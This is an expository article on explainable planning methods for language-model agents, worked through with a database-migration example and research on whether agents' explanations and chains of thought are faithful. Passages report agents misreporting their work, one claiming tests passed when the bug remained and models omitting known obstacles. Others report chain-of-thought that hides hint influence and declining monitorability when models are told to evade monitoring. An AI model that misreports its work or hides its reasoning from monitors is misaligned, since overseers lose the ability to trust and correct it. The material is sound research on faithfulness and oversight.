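# Explaining the plans of language-model agents with methods from explainable planning

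## Task models, user models and three ways to explain a plan

Explainable planning grew out of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Researchers build programs that explain to a person why a plan contains a certain step, why another plan would have been worse or impossible, and where the person's understanding of the task is wrong. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) surveyed the field in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, when it had been a focus area for only a couple of years. Many of the field's standard examples involve robots, such as a Mars rover whose operators do not understand why it turned back to base.

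The same questions now arise about language-model agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions, such as tool calls, over several steps to reach a goal. These agents usually plan in ordinary text, but explainable planning methods need a task model, an explicit symbolic description of the task, to compute their answers. Hierarchical explanation places a detailed step under a more general one. Model reconciliation corrects the user's beliefs about the task. State abstraction leaves out facts that an answer does not need.

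### What a planner searches

A task model lists the facts that can be true or false, such as whether a backup exists, and the actions that can change them. It also gives the starting state (the facts that hold initially) and the goal (the facts that must hold at the end). Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Planning researchers usually write task models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

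In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) write a task model as M = ⟨⟨F, A⟩, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts, A the set of actions, I the starting state and G the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. If an action's preconditions hold in a state, running the action adds some facts to the state and deletes others. The cost of a plan π in M, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if some action cannot run or the plan does not reach the goal. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

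A planner is a program that searches a task model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It begins in the starting state, finds the actions whose preconditions hold there, works out which state each one leads to, and continues from those states until it reaches the goal. An optimal planner returns a plan with the lowest total cost. The number of possible states doubles with each added fact, so four facts allow 16 states and 40 facts allow about a trillion. Checking a plan is easier than finding one. A verifier checks an existing plan against a task model, rules or a simulator and reports what fails.

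### A database migration

Suppose an operations team asks an agent to migrate a production database to a new layout, and wants the database to accept writes again at the end. Backing up costs 1, stopping writes costs 2, migrating costs 3 and resuming writes costs 1. Migration needs a backup and needs writes stopped. As a side effect it drops an old index. The core of the task model looks like this in PDDL:

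```
(:action back-up
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (backup-exists) (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:action stop-writes
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (not (writes-on)) (increase (total-cost) 2)))

(:action migrate
  :precondition (and (backup-exists) (not (writes-on)))
  :effect (and (migrated) (not (old-index)) (increase (total-cost) 3)))

(:action resume-writes
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (writes-on) (increase (total-cost) 1)))

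(:init (writes-on) (old-index) (= (total-cost) 0))
(:goal (and (migrated) (writes-on)))
```

Any fact missing from the starting state counts as false, so there is no backup at the outset.

The best plan is to back up, stop writes, migrate and resume writes, at a cost of 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7. The proof that nothing cheaper exists is short. Only `migrate` produces the new layout. It needs a backup, which only `back-up` produces, and it needs writes off, which only `stop-writes` brings about. The goal then requires writes on, so `resume-writes` has to follow. Every working plan therefore contains all four actions. (Stopping writes first and backing up second also costs 7.)

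A language-model agent could arrive at the same four steps by writing a numbered list, or by choosing one tool call after another without a list. Even if its wording matched a planner's output, no program would have checked the steps against stated preconditions or established that 7 is the lowest possible cost. A program would need a task model to do that, and a text plan does not by itself include one. Anyone who wants to apply the three methods to such an agent must first supply a task model.

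### Placing a step under a more general one

Hierarchical explanation uses a task decomposition, which is a plan that breaks each general step into the more detailed steps that carry it out. For the migration, the top step might be "migrate safely". It breaks into "prepare" (backing up and stopping writes, cost 3), "change the layout" (the migration itself, cost 3) and "restore service" (resuming writes, cost 1). A manager who wants to know what the agent is doing can read these general steps, and an engineer can also look at the detailed steps within "prepare".

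Some planners produce the layers as part of planning. In hierarchical task network planning, the task model includes general tasks and the permitted ways of breaking them down, and the planner refines the plan until only executable steps remain. In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues describe a hybrid approach that combines stepwise refinement with causal relationships, and note that people use the same principles when they plan.

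*Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) gives a formal method for generating explanations from hybrid plans, which contain causal, temporal and hierarchical relationships between actions. The explanation is an argument that uses these relationships at a suitable level of abstraction.

A causal argument links an action to the goal through the action's effects. In the migration, backing up makes `backup-exists` true, migrating requires that fact, and migrating achieves part of the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues describe this kind of chain as one of the best-known ways to explain why an action is in a plan. A hierarchical argument links an action to the larger tasks it belongs to. Writes are off because stopping them is part of preparing, and preparing is part of migrating safely. A program can derive both arguments directly from the plan and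 its task model.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) deals with robots whose control program keeps explicit beliefs and intentions, with some intentions nested inside others. For example, a household robot that is putting away a used cup drives to the dishwasher, which puzzles the person watching. The explanation should include the belief that triggered the move, that the dishwasher door is closed, and the robot's next action, opening the door. The conditions behind the larger intention of storing the cup are also relevant, because opening the dishwasher serves that intention.

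Experiments can partly answer how much of the hierarchy a person needs. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) tested whether subgoals alone are enough to explain how an agent gets from its current state to a target state. The results suggested that subgoals are enough for users who do not need to understand the transition in detail. Users who want to follow the whole process still need every step, and the paper leaves open how a system should find out which kind of user it has.

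Hierarchical explanation shows why a step is in the plan but does little to explain why the plan is better than the alternatives. An engineer who thinks the backup is optional will still think so after learning that it belongs to "prepare".

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

That engineer's trouble comes from what she believes. A user model is what the user believes about the task and the agent, or the system's estimate of those beliefs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares explaining a plan to different users with the way a physician explains a diagnosis one way to the patient and another, perhaps more technical way to her colleagues. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues had described earlier plan explanation, in which the planner justified its decisions in terms of its own model, as a soliloquy, and considered it wholly inadequate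 for most realistic settings.

Suppose the engineer does not know that migration needs a backup, that it needs writes stopped, or that it drops the old index. She knows the four actions, their costs and the goal. In her model, the lowest-cost plan is to migrate immediately, at a cost of 3, so the agent's plan appears to add 4 in unnecessary cost.

Model reconciliation explains a plan by telling the user the differences between the task model and the user model that make the plan look wrong. The formal definition needs two models. Write R for the agent's task model and H for the user model, and let π be a plan that is optimal in R, so that C(π, R) = C*(R). Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into single statements, such as "migrate has precondition backup-exists" or "migrate has cost 3". An edit adds or removes one statement in H, and only in the direction of R. An explanation is a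 set of edits that turns H into a new model H′ for which

C(π, H′) − C*(H′) < C(π, H) − C*(H).

An explanation must shrink the gap between the agent's plan π and the best plan in the user's model. It is complete when the gap is zero, which means π is now optimal in the user's model too.

The agent's plan costs 7 in every version of the engineer's model, so the gap depends only on her cheapest alternative:

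| What she learns about migration | Her cheapest plan | Cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Migrate | 3 | 4 |
| It drops the old index | Migrate | 3 | 4 |
| It needs a backup | Back up, migrate | 4 | 3 |
| It needs writes stopped | Stop writes, migrate, resume writes | 6 | 1 |
| It needs a backup and writes stopped | All four steps | 7 | 0 |
| All three facts | All four steps | 7 | 0 |

A full correction lists all 3 facts that differ. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a model patch explanation, and it is easy to compute because it includes every difference. The smallest complete explanation has 2 facts, the one about the backup and the one about the stopped writes. A single fact is not enough, because the engineer could still see a plan with a cost of 3, 4 or 6, depending on which fact was given. Replacing either of the 2 facts with the one about the index does not help, because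 the index is neither a precondition of any action nor part of the goal, so it does not change the cost of any plan.

Her question may be narrower. If she asks "why not back up and migrate live?", she has named a foil, the alternative a user has in mind when asking why the agent did not do something else. In her model this foil works and costs 4, but the single fact that migration needs writes stopped rules it out. Telling her this is an explanation by the definition above, because it reduces the gap from 4 to 1, but it is not a complete one. In her updated model, a plan that skips the backup costs 6, and she may well ask about that next.

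Reporting only the differences that concern actions in the plan would not shorten the explanation here, because all three concern `migrate`. In other cases, it can leave out the difference that matters. If the engineer believed there was a fifth action, such as a hot-swap tool that does not exist, that action would never appear in the agent's plan, so the explanation would not correct her belief.

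A complete explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. The 2017 paper shows this with a robot that may topple unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before it drives. The user does not know that driving requires either of these, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough at first, because the robot's plan (tuck, then drive) is then optimal in the user's model. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan appears to lack a step. A longer explanation avoids this by stating that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan then stays optimal in the user's model whatever other differences between the models the user learns about. Chakraborti and colleagues call explanations with this property monotonic. In the migration example, the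 two-fact explanation is already monotonic, because learning about the index later changes nothing.

Finding the smallest complete explanation can take a long time. The program starts from the user model and tries sets of edits, smallest first. After each set, it must solve a planning problem to check whether the agent's plan has become optimal. In a block-stacking domain, increasing the number of differences between the models from 3 to 10 raised the search time from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds on another. The smallest complete explanations had only one or two facts when the models had ten differences in a rover domain, but four or five facts when they had five differences in a logistics domain. The researchers made the user models for these tests by deleting parts of the task model at random, so the figures measure how the algorithm performs on random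 differences. Real users' misunderstandings may cluster quite differently.

### Leaving out what the answer does not need

This kind of reconciliation assumes that the user thinks about the task at the same level of detail as the planner. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) drops that assumption and represents a less expert user by a state abstraction, a simpler task model made by removing some facts from the full one.

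Let Λ be the set of facts to drop, so that each state s becomes s without Λ. The smaller model M′ is an abstraction of M if every move between states in M has a counterpart in M′. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) builds such a model by deleting the facts in Λ from all preconditions and effects, the starting state and the goal. Every plan that works in the full model then works in the simpler one, but the simpler one also allows plans that would fail in reality.

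Any plan that works in the full model also works in the simple one, so a foil that fails in the simple model must also fail in the full model. A short answer based on the simple model can therefore leave out much of the detail and still be correct that the foil fails.

The program might leave out three facts about the migration, concerning backups, writes and the old index. Keeping or dropping each fact gives eight models, from one that contains only the new layout to the full model. Sreedharan and colleagues call this arrangement a model lattice, in which each link connects two models that differ by one fact.

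The foil "migrate straight away" works in the simplest model, where `migrate` has no preconditions. It fails both in the model that mentions only backups and in the model that mentions only writes, so the program needs a way to choose between them. The method in the 2021 paper chooses the one that requires fewer changes to the user's model. Introducing backups takes two statements, that `back-up` creates a backup and that `migrate` requires one. Introducing writes takes five, since writes appear in the starting state, in the goal and in three actions. The program therefore answers that migration requires a backup and none exists yet.

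"Back up and migrate live", however, works in the model with backups alone and fails only once writes are added. The answer needs this extra detail because the question is about this plan.

For the general definition, let F now be the set of foils the user has raised, and let E be a set of facts. E is an explanatory set if every foil in F fails once the program has put the facts in E back into the user's model, wherever they occur. The best explanation is the explanatory set that changes the fewest statements.

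The program does not have to identify which of the eight models the user holds, because the foil rules out most of them. A person who proposes to migrate straight away presumably holds a model in which that works, which is true of only two of the eight. The explanation only has to refute the foil in the most abstract of the qualifying models, since the foil will then fail in the more detailed ones as well. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with the Mars rover. A novice asks why it does not drive directly to a rock and sample it, and the answer is that sampling requires a battery above 75%. An engineer asks why it does not drive there, charge from its solar cells and then sample. She evidently knows about the battery, so she needs to be told that the solar panels are not active.

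The choice is harder with several foils. The decision version of the problem is NP-complete (no known algorithm solves every case quickly), so Sreedharan and colleagues offer a greedy method that repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil defeated. Given both migration foils, the method first picks backups, which costs 2 and defeats one foil, over writes, which costs 5 and defeats both. It then has to add writes to defeat the other foil, for a total of 7, when writes alone would have cost 5. The papers state that the greedy cost is at most ln k times the lowest possible cost, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact defeats. That cannot hold for small k, since ln 1 is zero. The standard bound for this type of problem is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which allows up to 7.5 here. In practice the losses were small. On rover problems with four foils, the greedy method's explanations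 had an average cost of 11.42 against an optimum of 10.87, and took 49 seconds to produce instead of 204.

The 2021 paper tested whether people find the simpler models easier, using 28 students playing a box-pushing puzzle whose rules they had to discover. Whenever a player attempted an invalid move, one group received the full task model and the other an abstract version. The group with the abstract version finished in 163.5 seconds on average, against 200.9 for the other group, and reported a lower workload (8.4 against 10.1), mostly because of lower mental demand. These results are encouraging, but each group had only 14 people. The program chose the facts to show at random from the failed preconditions, so the study provides little evidence about whether the minimum-cost explanatory set is the best one to show.

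Separate evidence suggests that people explain plans this way themselves. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked 20 people why a constraint had made a plan worse or impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 94% corresponded to an abstraction of the problem. That share is generous, because the coders also extracted abstractions from answers that only described how two plans differed, as 37 of the 160 did. Krarup and colleagues use abstraction in the opposite direction from Sreedharan and colleagues, removing conditions until the two plans have the same cost and treating whatever they removed as the cause. For "migrate live", this means removing the requirement that writes be off. The best plan with writes on and the best plan overall then both have a cost of 4, which identifies the same fact.

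### What the methods take for granted

All three methods assume that the task model is correct. The migration model, however, treats backing up before and after stopping writes as equivalent, because it has no fact for how fresh a backup is. In a real database, a backup made before writes stop would miss any data that arrived in between. Explanations from this model will describe it accurately but omit that risk. Model reconciliation has a further problem because it only changes the user's beliefs to bring them closer to the agent's. If the engineer knew that a recent upgrade had made live migration safe, the method would treat her knowledge as an error and correct it.

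The methods differ in what they assume about the user. Basic hierarchical explanation needs no user model, though it still needs some way to choose which level to show. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the user model is known and available in PDDL, but concede that a real system would have to learn it. Much of the later work has tried to relax this assumption. State abstraction needs only a bounded user model, which can be any model in the lattice. In the basic version, the user's model may leave out parts of the task but may not contain errors.

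That restriction excludes even some simple misunderstandings. The engineer in the reconciliation example knows that backing up produces a backup but doesn't realise that migration requires one. No abstraction of the task model matches her beliefs, because dropping a fact removes it everywhere. The method in the 2021 paper handles such users by treating every fact as a possible source of error, then stating everything about the facts it selects. She would hear two statements about backups where reconciliation would give her one, but this is a small drawback because the method doesn't require knowing exactly what she believes.

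Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the user can compute an optimal plan from a task model as well as the planner can. That is reasonable with four actions, but with hundreds, a user could understand every fact in a complete explanation and still be unable to tell that the plan is now the best one. Foils require less reasoning from the user, because she only has to follow a single sequence of actions to the point where it fails.

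Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati address this difference in reasoning power, which they call the inferential capability gap, in their 2025 paper *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*. Their example is a robot chef that cannot bake a cake because there is no whisk. The robot's full planning problem includes the chance of slipping and all the limits on how its arm can move, but the task is impossible even without those complications. The system can therefore present a much simpler problem, as long as no simplification makes a true answer false. It can also show the user an attempt that fails at the mixing step. The paper calls such supporting material an explanatory witness. For "back up and migrate live", the witness has two steps: the backup succeeds, and then migration cannot run because writes are on. No such trace can establish that 7 is the lowest cost, because that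 claim covers every possible plan and needs an argument like the one for why all four actions are unavoidable.

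## What an agent's explanation must be true of

The explanations in the migration example have so far been claims about the task, such as that migrating requires a backup. We can use a task model to determine whether these claims are true. But people also ask an agent what it did and why it chose to do it, and a task model alone isn't enough to answer either question.

An explanation of an agent's plan can describe the task, the steps the agent ran, or the process that led it to choose the plan, and each needs its own evidence. A verifier or simulator can check claims about the task, meaning what the available actions require and bring about. A checker can compare claims about the steps with the execution record, which logs tool calls and their results. Claims about the process are by far the hardest to check. Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and whichever of the three it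 is presented as describing.

### One explanation, three checks

Suppose the agent finishes the migration and reports: "I stopped writes, backed up, migrated and resumed writes. I made the backup because migration requires one."

The report is true of the task. A verifier can run the four steps through the task model and find that every precondition holds when its step comes up, the goal holds at the end, and the cost is 7. The stated reason is also correct, since `migrate` has `backup-exists` as a precondition.

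The log, however, shows that the agent made the backup before it stopped writes. The verifier accepts either order because the task model does not distinguish a fresh backup from a stale one. But an engineer who trusts the report will wrongly believe that the backup cannot be missing any data.

Suppose the agent's prompt included a runbook with the instruction to back up before any database change. To find out why the agent chose to back up, a tester could run two versions of the task, one with the backup requirement removed from the migration tool and its documentation, and the other with only the runbook removed. If the agent still backs up in the first version and usually tries to migrate without a backup in the second, the runbook was probably the cause. The stated reason would then misstate why the agent backed up, even though it is true of migration. The tester needs many runs of each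 version, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

Conversely, an explanation can be true of the agent's actions and process but include a false belief about the task. Suppose an agent reports, "I backed up and tried to migrate live, because I took a backup to be the only requirement," when the task had other requirements. If the log contains both calls and the agent did rely on that belief, someone debugging the agent would want this explanation because it identifies the mistake.

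An agent's running commentary cannot serve as the execution record. In an example from *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), the bug-fixing agent RepairAgent wrote at one step that its fix had worked and all tests had passed, and at the next that the bug was still there. A reader could have checked which statement was true from a log of the test runs.

Reports can also mislead by leaving things out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Checking each sentence of a report against the log will not catch an omission, so the checker also has to go through the log and check that the report covers each failure that matters.

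### What a system's design allows people to check

How a system produces its plans determines which of these checks are available. A planner can compute the plan and leave only the wording to a language model. A language model can also draft the plan and pass it to a verifier, or write a task model for a planner to solve. Many agents use neither a planner nor a verifier and plan only in text.

| Design | Task | Actions | Process |
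|---|---|---|---|
| A planner computes the plan and a language model words it | Yes, if the task model is correct | With an execution record | Yes, because the planner's search chose the plan |
| A language model drafts and a verifier checks | Whether the plan works, but usually not whether it is the cheapest | With an execution record | Why the verifier rejected a draft, but not why the model wrote it |
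| A language model writes a task model and a planner solves it | Only relative to the task model it wrote | With an execution record | Why the planner chose the plan, but not why the model described the task that way |
| Text only | Not without an added verifier, simulator or expert | With an execution record | Only indirectly, through repeated tests |

A "yes" in the table means that the evidence exists, but the explanation's wording can still misrepresent it. When a language model puts a planner's correct plan into sentences, it may swap two steps or invent a reason, so someone has to compare the text with the planner's output.

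Letting the language model write the task model carries a less visible risk. If the language model leaves out the requirement that migration needs a backup, the planner will return "stop writes, migrate, resume writes" at a cost of 6 and can prove that no plan has a lower cost. That proof is valid only for the task model, so it doesn't show that the plan is right for the actual database.

The actions column is the same for all four designs because a plan, however it was produced, is not evidence that it was carried out. Checking whether a plan was carried out is easier for a text-only agent with a complete log than for a planner-backed system without one.

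### Whether agents carry out the plans they announce

For a single decision, an agent's announcement can nearly replace the log, because the agent usually does what it announced. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and write each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek-Reasoner gave a labelled decision in only 62% of its responses.

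The format greatly affected the measurement. When a program had to infer the decision from free text instead, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Claude Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program often picked the wrong option when the text mentioned several in passing. An agent whose statements will be compared with its log should therefore state its decisions in a fixed format.

Agents follow plans with several steps much less reliably. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act with it in view, choosing one action at a time and reading its result before choosing the next. A rule-based verifier counted a run as following the plan if every step the verifier could score appeared in the declared order, even with other actions in between.

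On household tasks, web tasks and bug fixing, between 12.1% and 44.6% of runs followed the plan, depending on the model and the benchmark. The paper's headline range of 22–45% omits its lowest result, for Gemma-4-26B on bug fixing. On WebArena, a second set of web tasks, the range was 42.2% to 67.9%.

Longer plans survived least often. On the household tasks, 36.5% to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps survived, compared with 4.8% to 21.4% of those with six or seven. Longer plans have more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test, but that explains only part of the drop. If each step had a constant 83% chance of surviving, about 43% of the shorter plans and 30% of the longer ones would survive.

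These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 household runs, the verifier's agreement with two human annotators had kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so people also find it hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents whose instructions included a plan to explore the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and then validate the patch. They analysed 21,120 runs and scored each on whether it covered the planned phases, kept them in order and stayed within them. For the order score, they note when each phase first occurs, find the longest subsequence in the planned order, and divide its length by the number of phases. The migration report lists stopping writes, backing up, migrating and resuming, which occur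 at positions 2, 1, 3 and 4 in the log. The longest subsequence in the listed order contains three of the four steps, so the score is 3/4.

Some models did not follow the plan they were given. When told to write the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall compliance with the standard plan, yet removing the plan cut its success rate substantially. A plan can evidently help an agent without accurately describing what the agent does, which is a good reason not to present it to users as a record of the agent's actions.

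One remedy is to have a program control the order of steps instead of the model. Oota and colleagues also built executors, programs that send the model one part of its plan at a time. With DeepSeek-V4 on the household tasks, success rose from 48% to 84% with an executor for hierarchical plans, and to 92% with one that tried several plans and kept the most promising result, though this second executor had the advantage of extra attempts. The executors guarantee the order of the steps but not that all of them run. Within the fixed budget, the hierarchical executor completed the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

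A well-written plan does not predict success either. When a language model graded the household plans, the correlation between a plan's grade and the task's outcome never exceeded 0.181. DeepSeek-V4's plans scored 2.84 out of 3 in the setting where it succeeded 48% of the time, and 2.53 in the one where it did so about 91% of the time.

### Whether the stated reasons drove the choice

Most evidence about the process comes from work on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wang describes two studies from 2023 that later work followed. Turpin and colleagues placed misleading cues in the input and found that models followed them without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself by cutting it short, rephrasing it or adding mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably did not depend on the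 part that changed.

Later work has mostly used versions of the cue test. The tester adds a hint to a question, keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and counts how often its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases for every combination of three tasks, three models and several types of hint. For two types of hint, it was missing in nearly all cases.

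The same paper disputes the usual conclusion and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, if both the runbook and the backup requirement influenced the migration agent, a report that mentions only the requirement would be incomplete but accurate. The hint test measures whether a model discloses one particular influence, which matters more to someone looking for hidden influences than to an engineer who wants to know whether the requirement influenced the agent at all.

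*Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought before they answer, and found much higher rates of faithfulness than the 2025 paper. One judging method rated 69.7% of responses as faithful and another rated 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, where the gap was 43 percentage points. Because the models and judging methods differ from those in the 2025 paper, the higher rates do not show that models have improved. A single faithfulness percentage means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

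*Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged the hint less often in their answers than in their reasoning. This result is more useful to anyone building explanations, because users often see only the answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the hint in 99.3% of its reasoning texts but in 79.9% of its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5% and 72.5%. These were the two most consistent models, and several others almost never mentioned in their answers what they had acknowledged in their reasoning.

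Even when a model's reasoning is visible, its decision may not follow from it. In part of his poker study, Wang had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance they would need to break even), the rule they were applying and their decision. Claude Haiku once estimated a 42% chance against pot odds of 16.7% and wrote that it should raise if the difference was above 5 points. It then called, giving the hand's marginal strength as its reason. Such errors made up a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable mistakes but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Of Claude Haiku's 218 cases, 99.5% erred toward caution, which suggests that a preference for caution, rather than poor arithmetic, had overridden the rule. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

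*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' reported beliefs and preferred next actions as they reasoned in simple grid worlds. Changes in individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action. But when the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from another decision and forced the agent to act, its action followed the inserted text. The reasoning text can therefore influence an agent's action even when its reported beliefs do not explain the choice.

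Developers also monitor chain-of-thought for misbehaviour, which works only if the text reveals what the model is doing. They call this property monitorability. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, but said its evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the problem to grow as OpenAI's models become more capable. They studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how far models can control what they write. Various parts of training and design increased one or the other. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, as the researchers acknowledge, but a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning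 has less need to put its real reasons in the text.

### Whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

It may be possible to judge an explanation without looking inside the model, by measuring its counterfactual simulatability, which is how well it lets a reader predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. For example, if an agent really makes a backup because the migration requires one, a reader of that explanation should be able to predict that the agent will skip the backup when the requirement is removed.

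*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines counterfactual simulatability with two measures, precision and generality. A reader sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, then either predicts the model's output for a changed input or says that the explanation isn't enough to predict it. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. Generality is the diversity of the inputs for which the reader can make a prediction. "I back up before any database change" is more general than "I backed up before this migration", but also easier to prove wrong.

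High precision can be misleading if the reader would have guessed correctly anyway. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a two-phase test to deal with this, in which the reader predicts first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

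(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose a reader correctly predicts whether the agent will make a backup in 6 of 10 changed migrations before reading the explanation, and in 8 of 10 after. The score is the gain of 0.2 divided by the largest possible gain of 0.4, or 50%. A score of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues used this score to argue that models' explanations of themselves deserve more credit than the hint tests suggest. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. Five other language models served as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

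Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict model behavior on yes/no questions. Of the two language models making predictions, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and the stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without explanations. The size of the gain also depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the questions.

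An explanation can be useful without being a true account of how the model reached its answer. In Hong and Roth's tests, explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than the reasoning written before it, although text written afterwards cannot have produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Across the five families, between 88% and 95% of the gain remained; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The loss of 5% to 12% is evidence that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but most of the gain came from information that another model could supply without access to the process.

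Averages also hide some serious failures. Depending on the model, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average score may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

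Yes/no answers and classifications are also much simpler than plans. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs, which no reader could predict word for word. It split each explanation into small pieces of information and kept only the changed inputs to which all of the pieces applied. Precision was the share of the expected pieces that appeared in the new output. Generality was one minus the average similarity between the kept inputs.

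They tried this on news summaries and medical suggestions, with human annotators scoring GPT-4 Turbo:

| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

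The news explanations look much better, but many of them make undemanding claims, such as that a summary should include the key event. The study had no phase without explanations, so we don't know how much of the 0.81 or 0.89 a reader would have predicted anyway. The medical results have a different weakness, because GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news. As a check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation and had it follow that explanation when answering the changed inputs. Precision rose to 1.00, which supports their view that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour more than the scoring.

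The same scoring could apply to an agent's plan, by changing the task and checking whether the new plan contains the steps that the explanation leads a reader to expect. Plans are probably more like medical suggestions than news summaries, because one new detail can change what the agent should do. For instance, if a migration tool no longer requires writes to be stopped, the plan no longer needs two of its four steps.

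## Putting a language model in front of a planner

A planner can answer many questions about a plan exactly, but the questions must be in a formal language that few users can write. Several research groups have therefore put a language model between the user and the planner. The model translates the user's question into a formal query, a planner or another symbolic program computes the answer, and the model puts that answer into ordinary words. This is the first of the four designs compared above.

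The language model can send a query that does not match what the user meant, pick an unhelpful answer out of several correct ones, or misstate a correct answer. The user sees a fluent paragraph in every case, so each step needs its own check.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in detail and reports a study with 131 participants. The system runs several copies of GPT-4.1-mini, each with its own prompt. One translates questions, one translates goals, one words the explanations and one suggests questions to ask.

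### Goals that cannot all be met

The system handles tasks with more goals than any single plan can achieve. The user chooses some goals to enforce, and the planner looks for a plan that achieves them. The user then asks about the goals that were left out and chooses again. The reference goals are all the goals under consideration.

In the paper's running example, a parent has three reference goals for the afternoon: shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and taking the children to their sports match (M). Cooking and the match both take place in the evening, so the parent cannot do both.

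A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, though each smaller set within it is achievable. The only one here is {C, M}. The paper prints it as two sets, {C} and {M}, but this is a misprint by its own definition, since the parent can do either one alone. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the remaining goals achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. The example has two, {C} and {M}.

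Let τ(G) be the planning task with goals G, and let G_ref be the reference goals. A set K ⊆ G_ref is a minimal unsolvable subset, or "conflict", if τ(K) has no plan but τ(K′) has one for every K′ ⊂ K. A set R ⊆ G_ref is a minimal correction set, or "correction", if τ(G_ref \ R) has a plan but τ(G_ref \ R′) has none for any R′ ⊂ R.

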